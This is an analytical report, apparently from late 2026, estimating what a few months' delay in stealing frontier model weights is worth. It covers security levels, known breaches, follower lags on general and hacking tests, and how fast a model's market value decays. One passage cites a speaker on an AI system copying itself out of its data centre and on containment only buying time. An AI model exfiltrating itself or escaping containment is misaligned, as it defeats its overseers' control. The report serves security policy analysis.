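# What delaying the theft of a frontier AI model by a few months is worth

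## What is being valued when the theft of an AI model is delayed?

A frontier AI model is a model at or near the highest capability of its time, whether or not its developer has released it. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, train such models at great cost. Rival states have reason to want copies, and many computer security specialists doubt that any company can stop a capable and determined state from stealing one. A company may still be able to make the theft take longer. The value of the added months depends largely on how soon newer models make the stolen model's capabilities common.

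### What a copy of the weights contains

A thief would copy the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. When a user types a question, computers combine the text with these numbers in a very long series of calculations to produce the answer. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, describes the weights as essentially a single computer file on the developer's systems. The file is large; in its report on securing model weights, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited an estimate in the terabytes for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

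Making that file costs far more than using it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It used an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running a finished model. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, with about four tokens to three English words. At that price, the money that reportedly trained GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Prices have changed a good deal since 2024, but training still costs far more than running a model, and theft is attractive because the thief pays only to run it. Besides computing power, RAND listed only one other requirement, the model's architecture, which is the layout of the calculation that uses the weights. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and an attacker might work it out from the weights themselves.

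*Certified Safe* treats possession of the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model, which slightly overstates their value. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how ready the US government is for AI-related threats, says more carefully that weights could in some cases give an attacker use of the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. The weights also come from a single training run and don't include the training data, code or research methods that the developer will use for the next model. In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart, the co-lead of an industry group working on protection against states, counted these "algorithmic secrets" as a separate target that is harder to guard, because a valuable one may fit into a couple of lines of code. A thief with the weights and enough chips can therefore run the model and strip out its safety training,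 but does not learn from the weights how to build its successor, so the stolen copy starts to become outdated from the day of the theft.

### Why delay became a goal

RAND's report sorts defences into five security levels according to the attackers they can probably stop. Level 1 protects against amateurs, level 2 against professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, and level 3 against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 is meant to stop most routine operations by the leading state hacking services. Level 5 is meant to stop most of the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority.

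RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that it was "not currently feasible" to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard practice. Some of the necessary work, such as rethinking how companies build data centres, might take years. A year later Thiergart guessed, from contact with the companies rather than a published audit, that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the level 3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's pessimism about level 5 is therefore not universally shared, but it is the reason the value of delay is worth considering.

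RAND's security levels describe which classes of attacker a system can probably stop, without specifying for how long. But RAND also scored methods of attack by the chance that a single operation could carry them out, and noted that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If, to use invented figures, a state has a 10 per cent chance of success in any given month, it will wait ten months on average. If better security halves the monthly chance, the average wait doubles to twenty months, and the chance that the weights are still safe after a year rises from about 28 to about 54 per cent. Over enough years the theft remains close to certain in both cases, but a defence that eventually fails can still be valuable because it delays the theft. However, real attackers learn from failure, and one who already has a foothold in the network does not start from scratch each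 month, so this calculation probably overstates how long the weights would stay safe.

### The public record of theft

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they warned that data centres may not withstand the strongest attackers. No confirmed theft from a frontier developer seems to have become public in the year since.

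RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It pointed to press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Those models ended up in public circulation, which is different from a state secretly taking a copy for itself.

The closest thing to a model theft in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs models for other businesses. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, described two intrusions by a financially motivated criminal group. In the second, on 24 October, the intruders came in through a cloud provider and reached the company's development machines. Greig mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" among the losses. Two Chinese-language accounts of the company's notice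 also mention model weights. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, says the intruders reached unfinished weights belonging to a few customers, and 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, calls the weights incomplete. It is unclear whether these were half-trained models or fragments of files. Fireworks is not a frontier developer, and the group usually resells stolen access to models. The case therefore qualifies the claim that nobody has taken weights, but does not overturn it for frontier models.

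The nearly empty record of model thefts is compatible with there having been none or several. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. A state that had copied a frontier model would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

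Other ways of taking AI technology are better documented. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, notes that an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and exposed design details, and that prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets in 2024. Companies can also copy part of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The Associated Press reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) that China dismissed the accusation. If the agencies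 are right, distillation has markedly shortened the companies' development times. Distillation doesn't require access to a model's weights, so securing the weights better does not prevent it. This matters a great deal for the value of delay, because a follower who can approach the leader by other means loses less by waiting for the stolen copy.

### Lead, gap and catch-up time

Commentators usually state the gap between American and Chinese AI in months. An article in The Cipher Brief, written after the success of DeepSeek's models, cited expert estimates of seven to ten months. Such a figure doesn't settle how much a theft would matter, because people use "ahead" for three different quantities.

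The lead is the number of months between the leader reaching the follower's present capability and the follower reaching it. The gap is the difference in capability between their best models today. The catch-up time is the number of months the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability if the leader stopped advancing.

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, are scored on a test where a higher score means more ability. A reaches 50 points on 1 January and B reaches 50 on 1 July, so A's lead is six months. The gap between their scores on 1 July depends on how much A has improved since January. The time B needs to catch up depends on both that improvement and B's pace.

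| A's score on 1 July | B's pace from July | Lead | Gap | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 points a month | 6 months | 30 points | 10 months |
| 56 | 3 points a month | 6 months | 6 points | 2 months |
| 80 | 10 points a month | 6 months | 30 points | 3 months |

Theft delay is the time between the end of a model's training and the thief's obtaining its weights. Suppose B steals the model A finished on 1 July, with a theft delay of three months. In the first row, B is at 59 points by 1 October, and the stolen model takes it to 80, seven months before B would have got there alone. In the second row, B is also at 59, so the stolen 56-point model is worse than its own. In the third row, B reaches 80 on its own the day it gets the weights. The lead and the delay are the same in all three rows, but the theft is worth seven months of progress in the first and nothing in the other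 two.

In practice, B's pace will not stay constant, and B might match A at writing software but trail badly at finding security flaws, which a single score would not show. Outsiders can compare only the models they can test, whereas the theft delay runs from the end of training, which may come well before release. The Cipher Brief's article argues that unreleased models are what a foreign state would most want to steal. If so, a theft could erase a longer lead than the public sees.

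### What the months might buy

The most direct benefit of delay is that the thief gets an older model. By then the leading developer may have a better one, but a model two generations behind may still be the best the thief has ever had. The theft becomes pointless only if the thief could by then have obtained a substitute, meaning a model good enough for the same purpose, by developing, distilling or buying one, or by downloading one for free.

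Delay also gives time to defenders, the people who protect computers and other systems from attack. Companies already use AI models to search for weaknesses in software, and a stolen model could help hostile hackers search for the same ones. If defenders have the model first, they can repair some of these flaws before attackers find them. Delay brings this benefit only if defenders have access to the model and use it during that time.

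A third use of the delay is safety work by the developer. A company that fears a rival close behind has a motive to rush its testing, and slowing down is less of a disadvantage if the rival cannot steal the weights. Thiergart made a related case about an AI system that tries to copy itself out of the data centre, arguing that no containment would hold a superhuman system indefinitely but that strong containment could buy time to find better solutions. In both situations, the delay makes it easier to be cautious but does not ensure that anyone will be.

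Finally, delay might improve one state's position in a contest with another. The argument that this effect would be large depends on AI systems that do AI research. The Cipher Brief's article warns that stealing internal models of this kind could help China reach lasting parity with the United States. Thiergart expects progress to snowball once AI carries out most of the research, and thinks that a leading developer set back at that point might never recover. But Thiergart was talking about a setback caused by sabotage, and described its length only as "days, weeks, months". If progress doesn't snowball, delaying a theft by a few months may give a state only a few months' advantage.

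These benefits can't simply be added together, because a developer that uses three months of its lead for testing no longer has those three months of lead over a rival state. They also require different lengths of delay, since repairing widely used software may take longer than the thief needs to build a substitute for the model.

Much reasoning about delaying theft assumes that a new generation of models arrives every six to eighteen months. This assumption needs testing, which is difficult because a new version number may mark a large step in ability or a trivial one. The value of a delay depends heavily on the interval between generations. If it is eighteen months, a three-month delay means the thief loses a sixth of the model's time at the frontier. If it is six months, the thief loses half, and if it is three months, the successor is finished just as the thief gets the stolen copy.

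## How often do frontier models arrive, and how far behind are the followers?

Anthropic and OpenAI release a new top model every two to three months, and Google has lately been faster. Not every release makes the previous model obsolete, and version numbers are a poor guide to which ones do. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, scores 150 on it. The table leaves out small and mid-size models, the costlier "Pro" versions and several models from the second half of 2026.

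| Developer | Model | Release | Days since the model above | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | – | 145 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 | 150 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | 155 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | 156 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 54 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 | 166 |
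| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 | 174 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | 150 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 | 150 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 | 154 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 156 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 156 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 158 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | by 23 October 2026 | – | above 166 |
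| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | – | 147 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 154 | 153 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 | 157 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | by 23 October 2026 | – | 166 |

The dates up to April 2026 come from Epoch AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the number of days since Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came out, which puts their releases on 9 June and 1 September. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The October scores come from *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and the score for Fable 5.2 comes from a later issue (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

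Releases in the table are on average 77 days apart for Anthropic and 52 days apart for OpenAI, counting OpenAI's releases up to GPT-5.5. Google went about five months between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

### Small steps and large ones

Several of these releases barely changed the score. GPT-5.1 scored no higher than GPT-5, and Opus 4.7 scored less than one point above Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's error range for Opus 4.7 is 153 to 164, so a one-point difference means very little. But Opus 4.6 scored more than five points above Opus 4.5, though its version number also rose by only 0.1.

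Eight points is a reasonable measure of a large jump, since it is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI eight and a half months. Anthropic gained almost ten points in the four and a half months between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.1, and another eight in the ten weeks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The ten-week gain is less certain than it looks, because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results come in, and its score for GPT-5.2 changed by almost two points between two editions. But Bogaart and colleagues also judged Fable 5.2 to be above the earlier trend.

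The gap between GPT-5 and the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is much larger, at 24 points over 29 months. The frontier then rose another 24 points in 15 months, from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2.

"Six to eighteen months" therefore no longer describes the interval between releases at any of the three companies. It was about right for an eight-point jump until the spring of 2026, but is now probably too long for that too. It still fits a jump as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The assumption that a new generation arrives every year or so makes sense only for jumps of that size, because a thief who gets a model a year late will have missed several smaller ones.

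### Converting months into ability

Index points have no everyday meaning, so a second measure helps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

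On that trend, a lead of *t* months multiplies the time horizon by 2 to the power of *t*/3.6. Three months gives a factor of about 1.8, six months about 3.2 and ten months almost 7. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. If the trend held exactly, a model three months older would reach about 15 hours, and one six months older about eight and a half.

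The doubling time seems fairly reliable for METR's own tasks. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and it changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters less for valuing a delay, which depends on the ratio between an older and a newer model's horizons rather than on the exact hours. METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the doubling time.

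There is more reason to doubt that the tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes internally. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. If Naam is right, a three-month delay sets a thief back by less than a factor of 1.8 on messy, open-ended work. The 1.8 figure is probably a better guide for work whose results can be checked, such as finding a way to break into a program.

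The value of a month's lead also changes over time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The main result is that capabilities have advanced roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, though the range of uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. If the central estimate is right, a three-month lead today contains as much progress as a six-month lead did in 2024 or early 2025.

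### How far behind the followers are

The usual way to measure a follower's lag is to take the score of its newest model and look up when a leading model first reached that score. Using this method, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were three months behind the best closed models in October 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) repeated the measurement in May 2026 and found an average lag of four months, or eight points on the index, for the year to date. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, whether open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

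Raschka used a different index, from Artificial Analysis, and dated everything to the day. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. It matched a score that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

All these figures are leads, not catch-up times, and the two can differ a lot. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Moonshot's open-weight models improved from 145.6 to 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, or about 1.1 points a month. At that pace, they would have needed about seven months to close the average gap of eight points, while the measured lead was four months.

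For a state that wants a model for hacking, the model's hacking ability matters more than its general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability directly. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it estimated that recent open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

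AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, in four grades of difficulty from novice to expert. The second was a simulated company network that had about 20 computers and no defenders. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

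Epoch AI has its own cyber index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that the best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026, and several groups compared it with American models at about the same time. One of them was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart. Another comparison, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an Artificial Analysis index of general ability.

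| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closest earlier American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

GLM-5.2 was thus three or seven months behind, depending on the test. The lag may be larger on the long network attack because that test requires a model to follow a plan over many steps as well as know about hacking. AISI could not tell which of these abilities GLM-5.2 lacked when it got stuck. AISI also trusts the network result less because it comes from fewer tests.

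The measured gap also depends on whether a test's questions are public, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. In the spring of 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind the closed frontier on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Part of that difference may be an artefact of how the models are run. To keep their questions secret, testers often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use other companies, which sometimes run the models badly. Even so, the private tests are probably closer to what a thief would experience, since real targets are not in any published set of questions.

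The age of a test also affects how large the gap looks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sorts tests into eras, and those that defined the frontier in mid-2023 included simple multiple-choice questions. A follower looks close on a test where the leaders already score near the maximum, because the leaders have little room left to improve.

Open-weight and Chinese models overlap heavily, but they are different groups. Amazon's Ergo is open and American, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Epoch AI's seven-month average for China includes the years when the lag was longest. For a Chinese state agency considering theft, the relevant comparison is the best Chinese model, open or not, while for a criminal group or a state with no AI industry, it is the best open-weight model from any country.

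Finally, some figures give the lag on the day of a release and others give it between releases. A follower's lag is smallest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a day every day until its next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind on release in late July. If no other open-weight model had overtaken it, it would have been about 194 days behind just before it was replaced. The average lag between the two releases would then have been nearly five months, compared with two or three months on the release days themselves. A thief does not choose the date on which a theft succeeds, so the average is the better figure.

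### How Kimi compares with American models

Kimi K3 shows how far a model's general ability and hacking ability can diverge. When Moonshot presented it in July 2026, the open-model newsletter Interconnects judged it the closest an open model had come to the frontier since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index.

AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability, and it did much worse in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 known flaws in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser, and scored how far a model got in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The hardest stage is arbitrary code execution, at which an attacker can run any program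 on the victim's machine. The leading American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 for none.

On AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker who can try ten times may care more about that one success than about the average.

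Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed in October, came closer to the frontier. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that Artificial Analysis scored it above Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and below only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so it had almost no lag on that index. On hacking, the lag was four or five months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it performed about as well as that Anthropic model, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

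The general figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a stolen model would add to a state's hacking ability. A Chinese agency that could use Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October would have gained little general ability by stealing Fable 5.1, but it could still have gained several months in hacking by stealing the American model that was best at hacking.

### Unreleased models and the true lead

Every lag so far is the time between two public releases. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For a theft, the relevant dates are when the models finished training.

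The leader's true lead is its public lead plus the time it keeps its finished model private, minus the time the follower keeps its own private. If the leader keeps its model private for three months and the follower for one, a public lead of four months corresponds to a true lead of six. The public lead is accurate if both keep their models private equally long, and too high if the follower does so for longer.

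American developers probably hold their models longer before release. They test some for dangerous abilities first and do not release others at all. Epoch AI's data, for example, include a Google DeepMind mathematics system from May 2026 that the company had not released. A follower trying to win customers has more reason to publish quickly. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later. The size of the correction is a guess, because neither side publishes when training ends and Chinese companies may also have better models than they have released.

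The effect of a theft delay also depends on how long the developer holds a model before releasing it. If a developer keeps a model private for three months and security delays the thief by the same three months, the thief gets the weights on the day the public gets access. Without the delay, the thief would have had the model for three months while outsiders might not have known it existed.

### Will the lag grow?

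In the summer of 2026, some analysts thought Kimi K3 could narrow China's gap with the United States to within "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly did so on general indexes in October. But Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days after Moonshot published the weights, and Fable scored 368 on Raschka's index to Kimi's 337.

More recent forecasts suggest the opposite, because a US rule of November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to these chips abroad. The company has an interest in making the rule sound damaging, and may not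 lose all access. But computing power is already very unevenly spread. Bogaart and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 at 72 per cent, and the Chinese share at about 10 per cent.

Less frequent releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Suppose every major Moonshot model is three months behind on the day it appears. With a release every six months, the lag grows from three months to nine before the next model arrives, and averages six. With a release every twelve months, it grows from three to fifteen and averages nine. A company short of chips would probably also be further behind on release day, which would raise both averages. Distillation could offset some of this because it needs far less computing power than training from scratch.

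The rule took effect on 19 November, after Moonshot had finished Kimi K3.1 Pro, so no one has measured the rule's effect yet. If the lag grows, stealing an American model becomes more attractive to a Chinese agency, and each month of delay keeps the agency dependent on a weaker Chinese model. If the leaders keep speeding up, as METR's assessment suggests, the difference in ability could widen even if the lag in months stays the same.

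## How fast does a stolen model lose its value?

A model copied in 2024 works as well today as it did then, so it loses value only because better or cheaper models appear. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how quickly this happens to models that companies sell, and found that a frontier model typically loses half its market share in about three months. But some of what a thief wants from a model lasts much longer than its popularity with customers.

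### How quickly customers leave a model

The sales data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers pay to use models from nearly every major AI company. Customers pay the AI company's list price plus a small fee, and can switch models by changing one name in their code. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly sales of 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026, mostly from archived copies of OpenRouter's public rankings. They define a version as a fixed set of weights, so an updated model counts as a new version.

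They then followed 62 frontier versions, each among the most capable tenth of versions available in the week it appeared. They calculated each version's share of all spending on paid models, starting from its fourth week on sale to leave out the period when customers were still adopting it. The median version lost half its share in the next twelve weeks, three-quarters in twenty weeks and 96 per cent in a year. Companies typically keep a version available for 16 months, long after most customers have moved on.

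Newer versions from rival companies took about four-fifths of the share that a frontier version lost in its first year. The company's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers move between models from the same company. Changes to a version's own price, which companies rarely make after release, did not cause the loss. The four-fifths figure is fairly uncertain because it rests on only 28 versions that were still on sale after a year. With a different definition of a frontier version, it falls to about two-thirds.

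A stolen model would generally go out of date even if the company that trained it never released another. The release rate of the whole industry matters most, and it is far higher than that of any one company. Zhang and colleagues looked closely at four leading versions and found that each faced a new rival of similar or greater capability more than once every two weeks. Sometimes, though, a company's own next release displaces its model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 per cent of all spending on OpenRouter in early 2025, and lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

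### The formula behind the decline

Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with a standard economic model of how customers choose between products. Each customer weighs capability and price, and also has preferences that differ from those of other customers. If prices stay the same and rivals keep pace with the frontier, a version's share shrinks at this rate:

decay rate = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ (theta) is how sensitive customers are to capability, g is how fast rivals' capability grows, and s is the version's share of the market. The formula includes the factor 1 − s because only the rest of the market improves and draws customers away. For most versions s is tiny, so the factor hardly matters.

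Capability is measured in standard deviations across the models on sale. Zhang and colleagues estimate θ at 2.74, which means that one extra standard deviation of capability multiplies a version's market share by about fifteen. The frontier advanced by 1.03 standard deviations a year (g), and the average frontier version had 1.6 per cent of the market, leaving 98.4 per cent to other versions. Multiplying 2.74 by 0.984 and 1.03 gives a decay rate of about 2.78 a year. At that rate, a version's share halves roughly every thirteen weeks, and about 6 per cent of it is left after a year. A separate calculation from the sales data, which uses neither θ nor g, gave a rate of 2.56 a year.

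The formula also predicts that a model loses value faster in uses where customers care more about capability. OpenRouter sorts requests into twelve uses, and the table shows seven. The half-life is the time a frontier version takes to lose half its share of the tokens in a given use.

| Use | Sensitivity to capability (θ) | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.0 | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 2.1 | 14 weeks |
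| Finance | 2.2 | 19 weeks |
| Legal work | 1.5 | 22 weeks |
| Role-play | 2.2 | 29 weeks |
| Trivia | 0.5 | 37 weeks |
| Translation | 1.8 | no decline |

Programming makes up half of the classified tokens and has the fastest decline. Across all twelve uses, the measured rates averaged 96 per cent of the predicted ones. Translation is the clear exception, partly because customers keep adopting a version for translation during most of its first year. The formula predicts a loss of about 3 per cent a week, but even measured from the version's peak, its share falls at only about a third of that rate.

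Another test gave the formula less support. If customers leave for more capable models, a very capable new model should take more of an existing version's share than a mediocre one. Zhang and colleagues found no such relationship in the eight weeks after a rival's release. They attribute this to overlapping releases, because on average three comparable models came out in each eight-week period. That is plausible, but it means the formula is better supported as a description of averages than of the effect of any single release.

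### Why a stolen copy ages differently

An OpenRouter customer can switch to the newest American model on the day it goes on sale. A state hacking service might buy access too, but the seller could then see its requests, refuse them or close the account. For secret work, the service's alternatives to the stolen model are other models it can run on its own computers, and these lag behind the frontier.

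Zhang and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how far open-weight models lag the frontier. The gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model narrowed from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations between early 2024 and May 2026. At 1.03 standard deviations of progress a year, the lag fell from about nine months to four and a half, close to the four-month average that Epoch AI measured by another method. With θ at 2.74, even the smaller gap would give the frontier model nearly three times the market share of an otherwise equal open-weight model.

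Market share also measures only a model's value relative to others on offer. A thief may care more about its absolute value, meaning whether it can do a particular job at all. The two can diverge widely. In the same sales data, spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so a version could lose over 90 per cent of its share and still earn nearly as much. Among versions still on sale after a year, the median one earned only 8 per cent less than in its fourth week.

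That figure probably overstates how well old models hold their value, because it leaves out versions that companies had already withdrawn and because OpenRouter has grown faster than the AI companies. If OpenRouter had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the median version's earnings would have fallen by 67 to 78 per cent. Still, many customers clearly keep paying for models that are far from the best.

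Hacking shows why absolute value matters for theft. A model that can find a flaw in a program today can still find it next year, unless someone has repaired or replaced the program. Better models elsewhere do not reduce this ability, and they can shorten its useful life only if the program's owner uses them to find the flaw first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the risks from stolen weights to those from open-weight models, except that stolen models may have none of the safeguards. Few of those risks depend on the model being the best in the world.

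Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists reasons for stealing a model. The table adds hacking to the main ones and sorts them by how long a stolen model stays useful for each.

| Thief's aim | What makes the model less useful | Does it lose value as the frontier moves? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access to the public | Better or cheaper models on the market | Yes, within weeks |
| Selling the weights to another state | A comparable open-weight model | Yes, within months |
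| Speeding up the thief's own AI research | Better models of the thief's own | Yes, but finished research keeps its value |
| Breaking into computer systems | Repairs to the software | Only if defenders use newer models |
| Mass surveillance | Very little | Hardly |
| Developing weapons | Very little, if the model is capable enough | Hardly |

The uses of a stolen model that lose value fastest are also the ones Banerjee considers least attractive. A state such as Russia lacks the chips and scale to undercut OpenAI's prices, so it would not make money by offering the model to the public. Other states would have little reason to buy the weights if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research.

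A stolen model can stay useful after the theft has stopped making a difference. If a state would have had an equally good model by March anyway, the theft does not change what it can do from March onwards, however dangerous the model is. Old models hold their value best in uses such as translation, for which substitutes also tend to be easy to find. A theft adds most when the model has an ability that stays useful and is hard to get elsewhere. Finding flaws in software that its owners seldom update could be such an ability, until a freely available model does it equally well.

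The thief's actions before a substitute arrives can also have permanent effects. A state that uses a stolen model to copy a rival's secret files keeps the files after the model is obsolete.

### What a developer carries into its next model

Training a model also leaves the developer with things it can reuse, including data, methods, infrastructure and pretrained bases, which are general models from which a company makes several finished versions. Zhang and colleagues estimated how fast these reusable assets lose value from 47 occasions when a release improved a developer's position relative to the five leading developers. These leads shrank at a rate of 0.5 to 0.7 a year, compared with 3.2 for the revenue share of a single version. At that slower rate, about half of a lead is left after 12 to 17 months. The estimate is loose, with one variant ranging from 0.17 to 1.42 a year.

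If what is stolen lost value at the same rates, a three-month delay would remove about 55 per cent of the value of a model version, but only 12 to 16 per cent of the value of the data and methods behind it. Delay would therefore protect a developer's current model much more than its research secrets.

The weights alone give a thief little of the developer's methods, which keep their value longer than the model does, although a thief with enough skill and computing power could use the weights as a base for further training. But Banerjee thinks an intruder who could take the weights would probably have taken many of the methods too. In that case, everything stolen, taken together, would lose value much more slowly than the model.

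### The falling price of the same ability

Even a thief whose task never changes may eventually drop the stolen model, because newer models can do the same work for less. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cost of reaching a given score with the cheapest capable model on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They estimated that this cost fell about thirteenfold a year.

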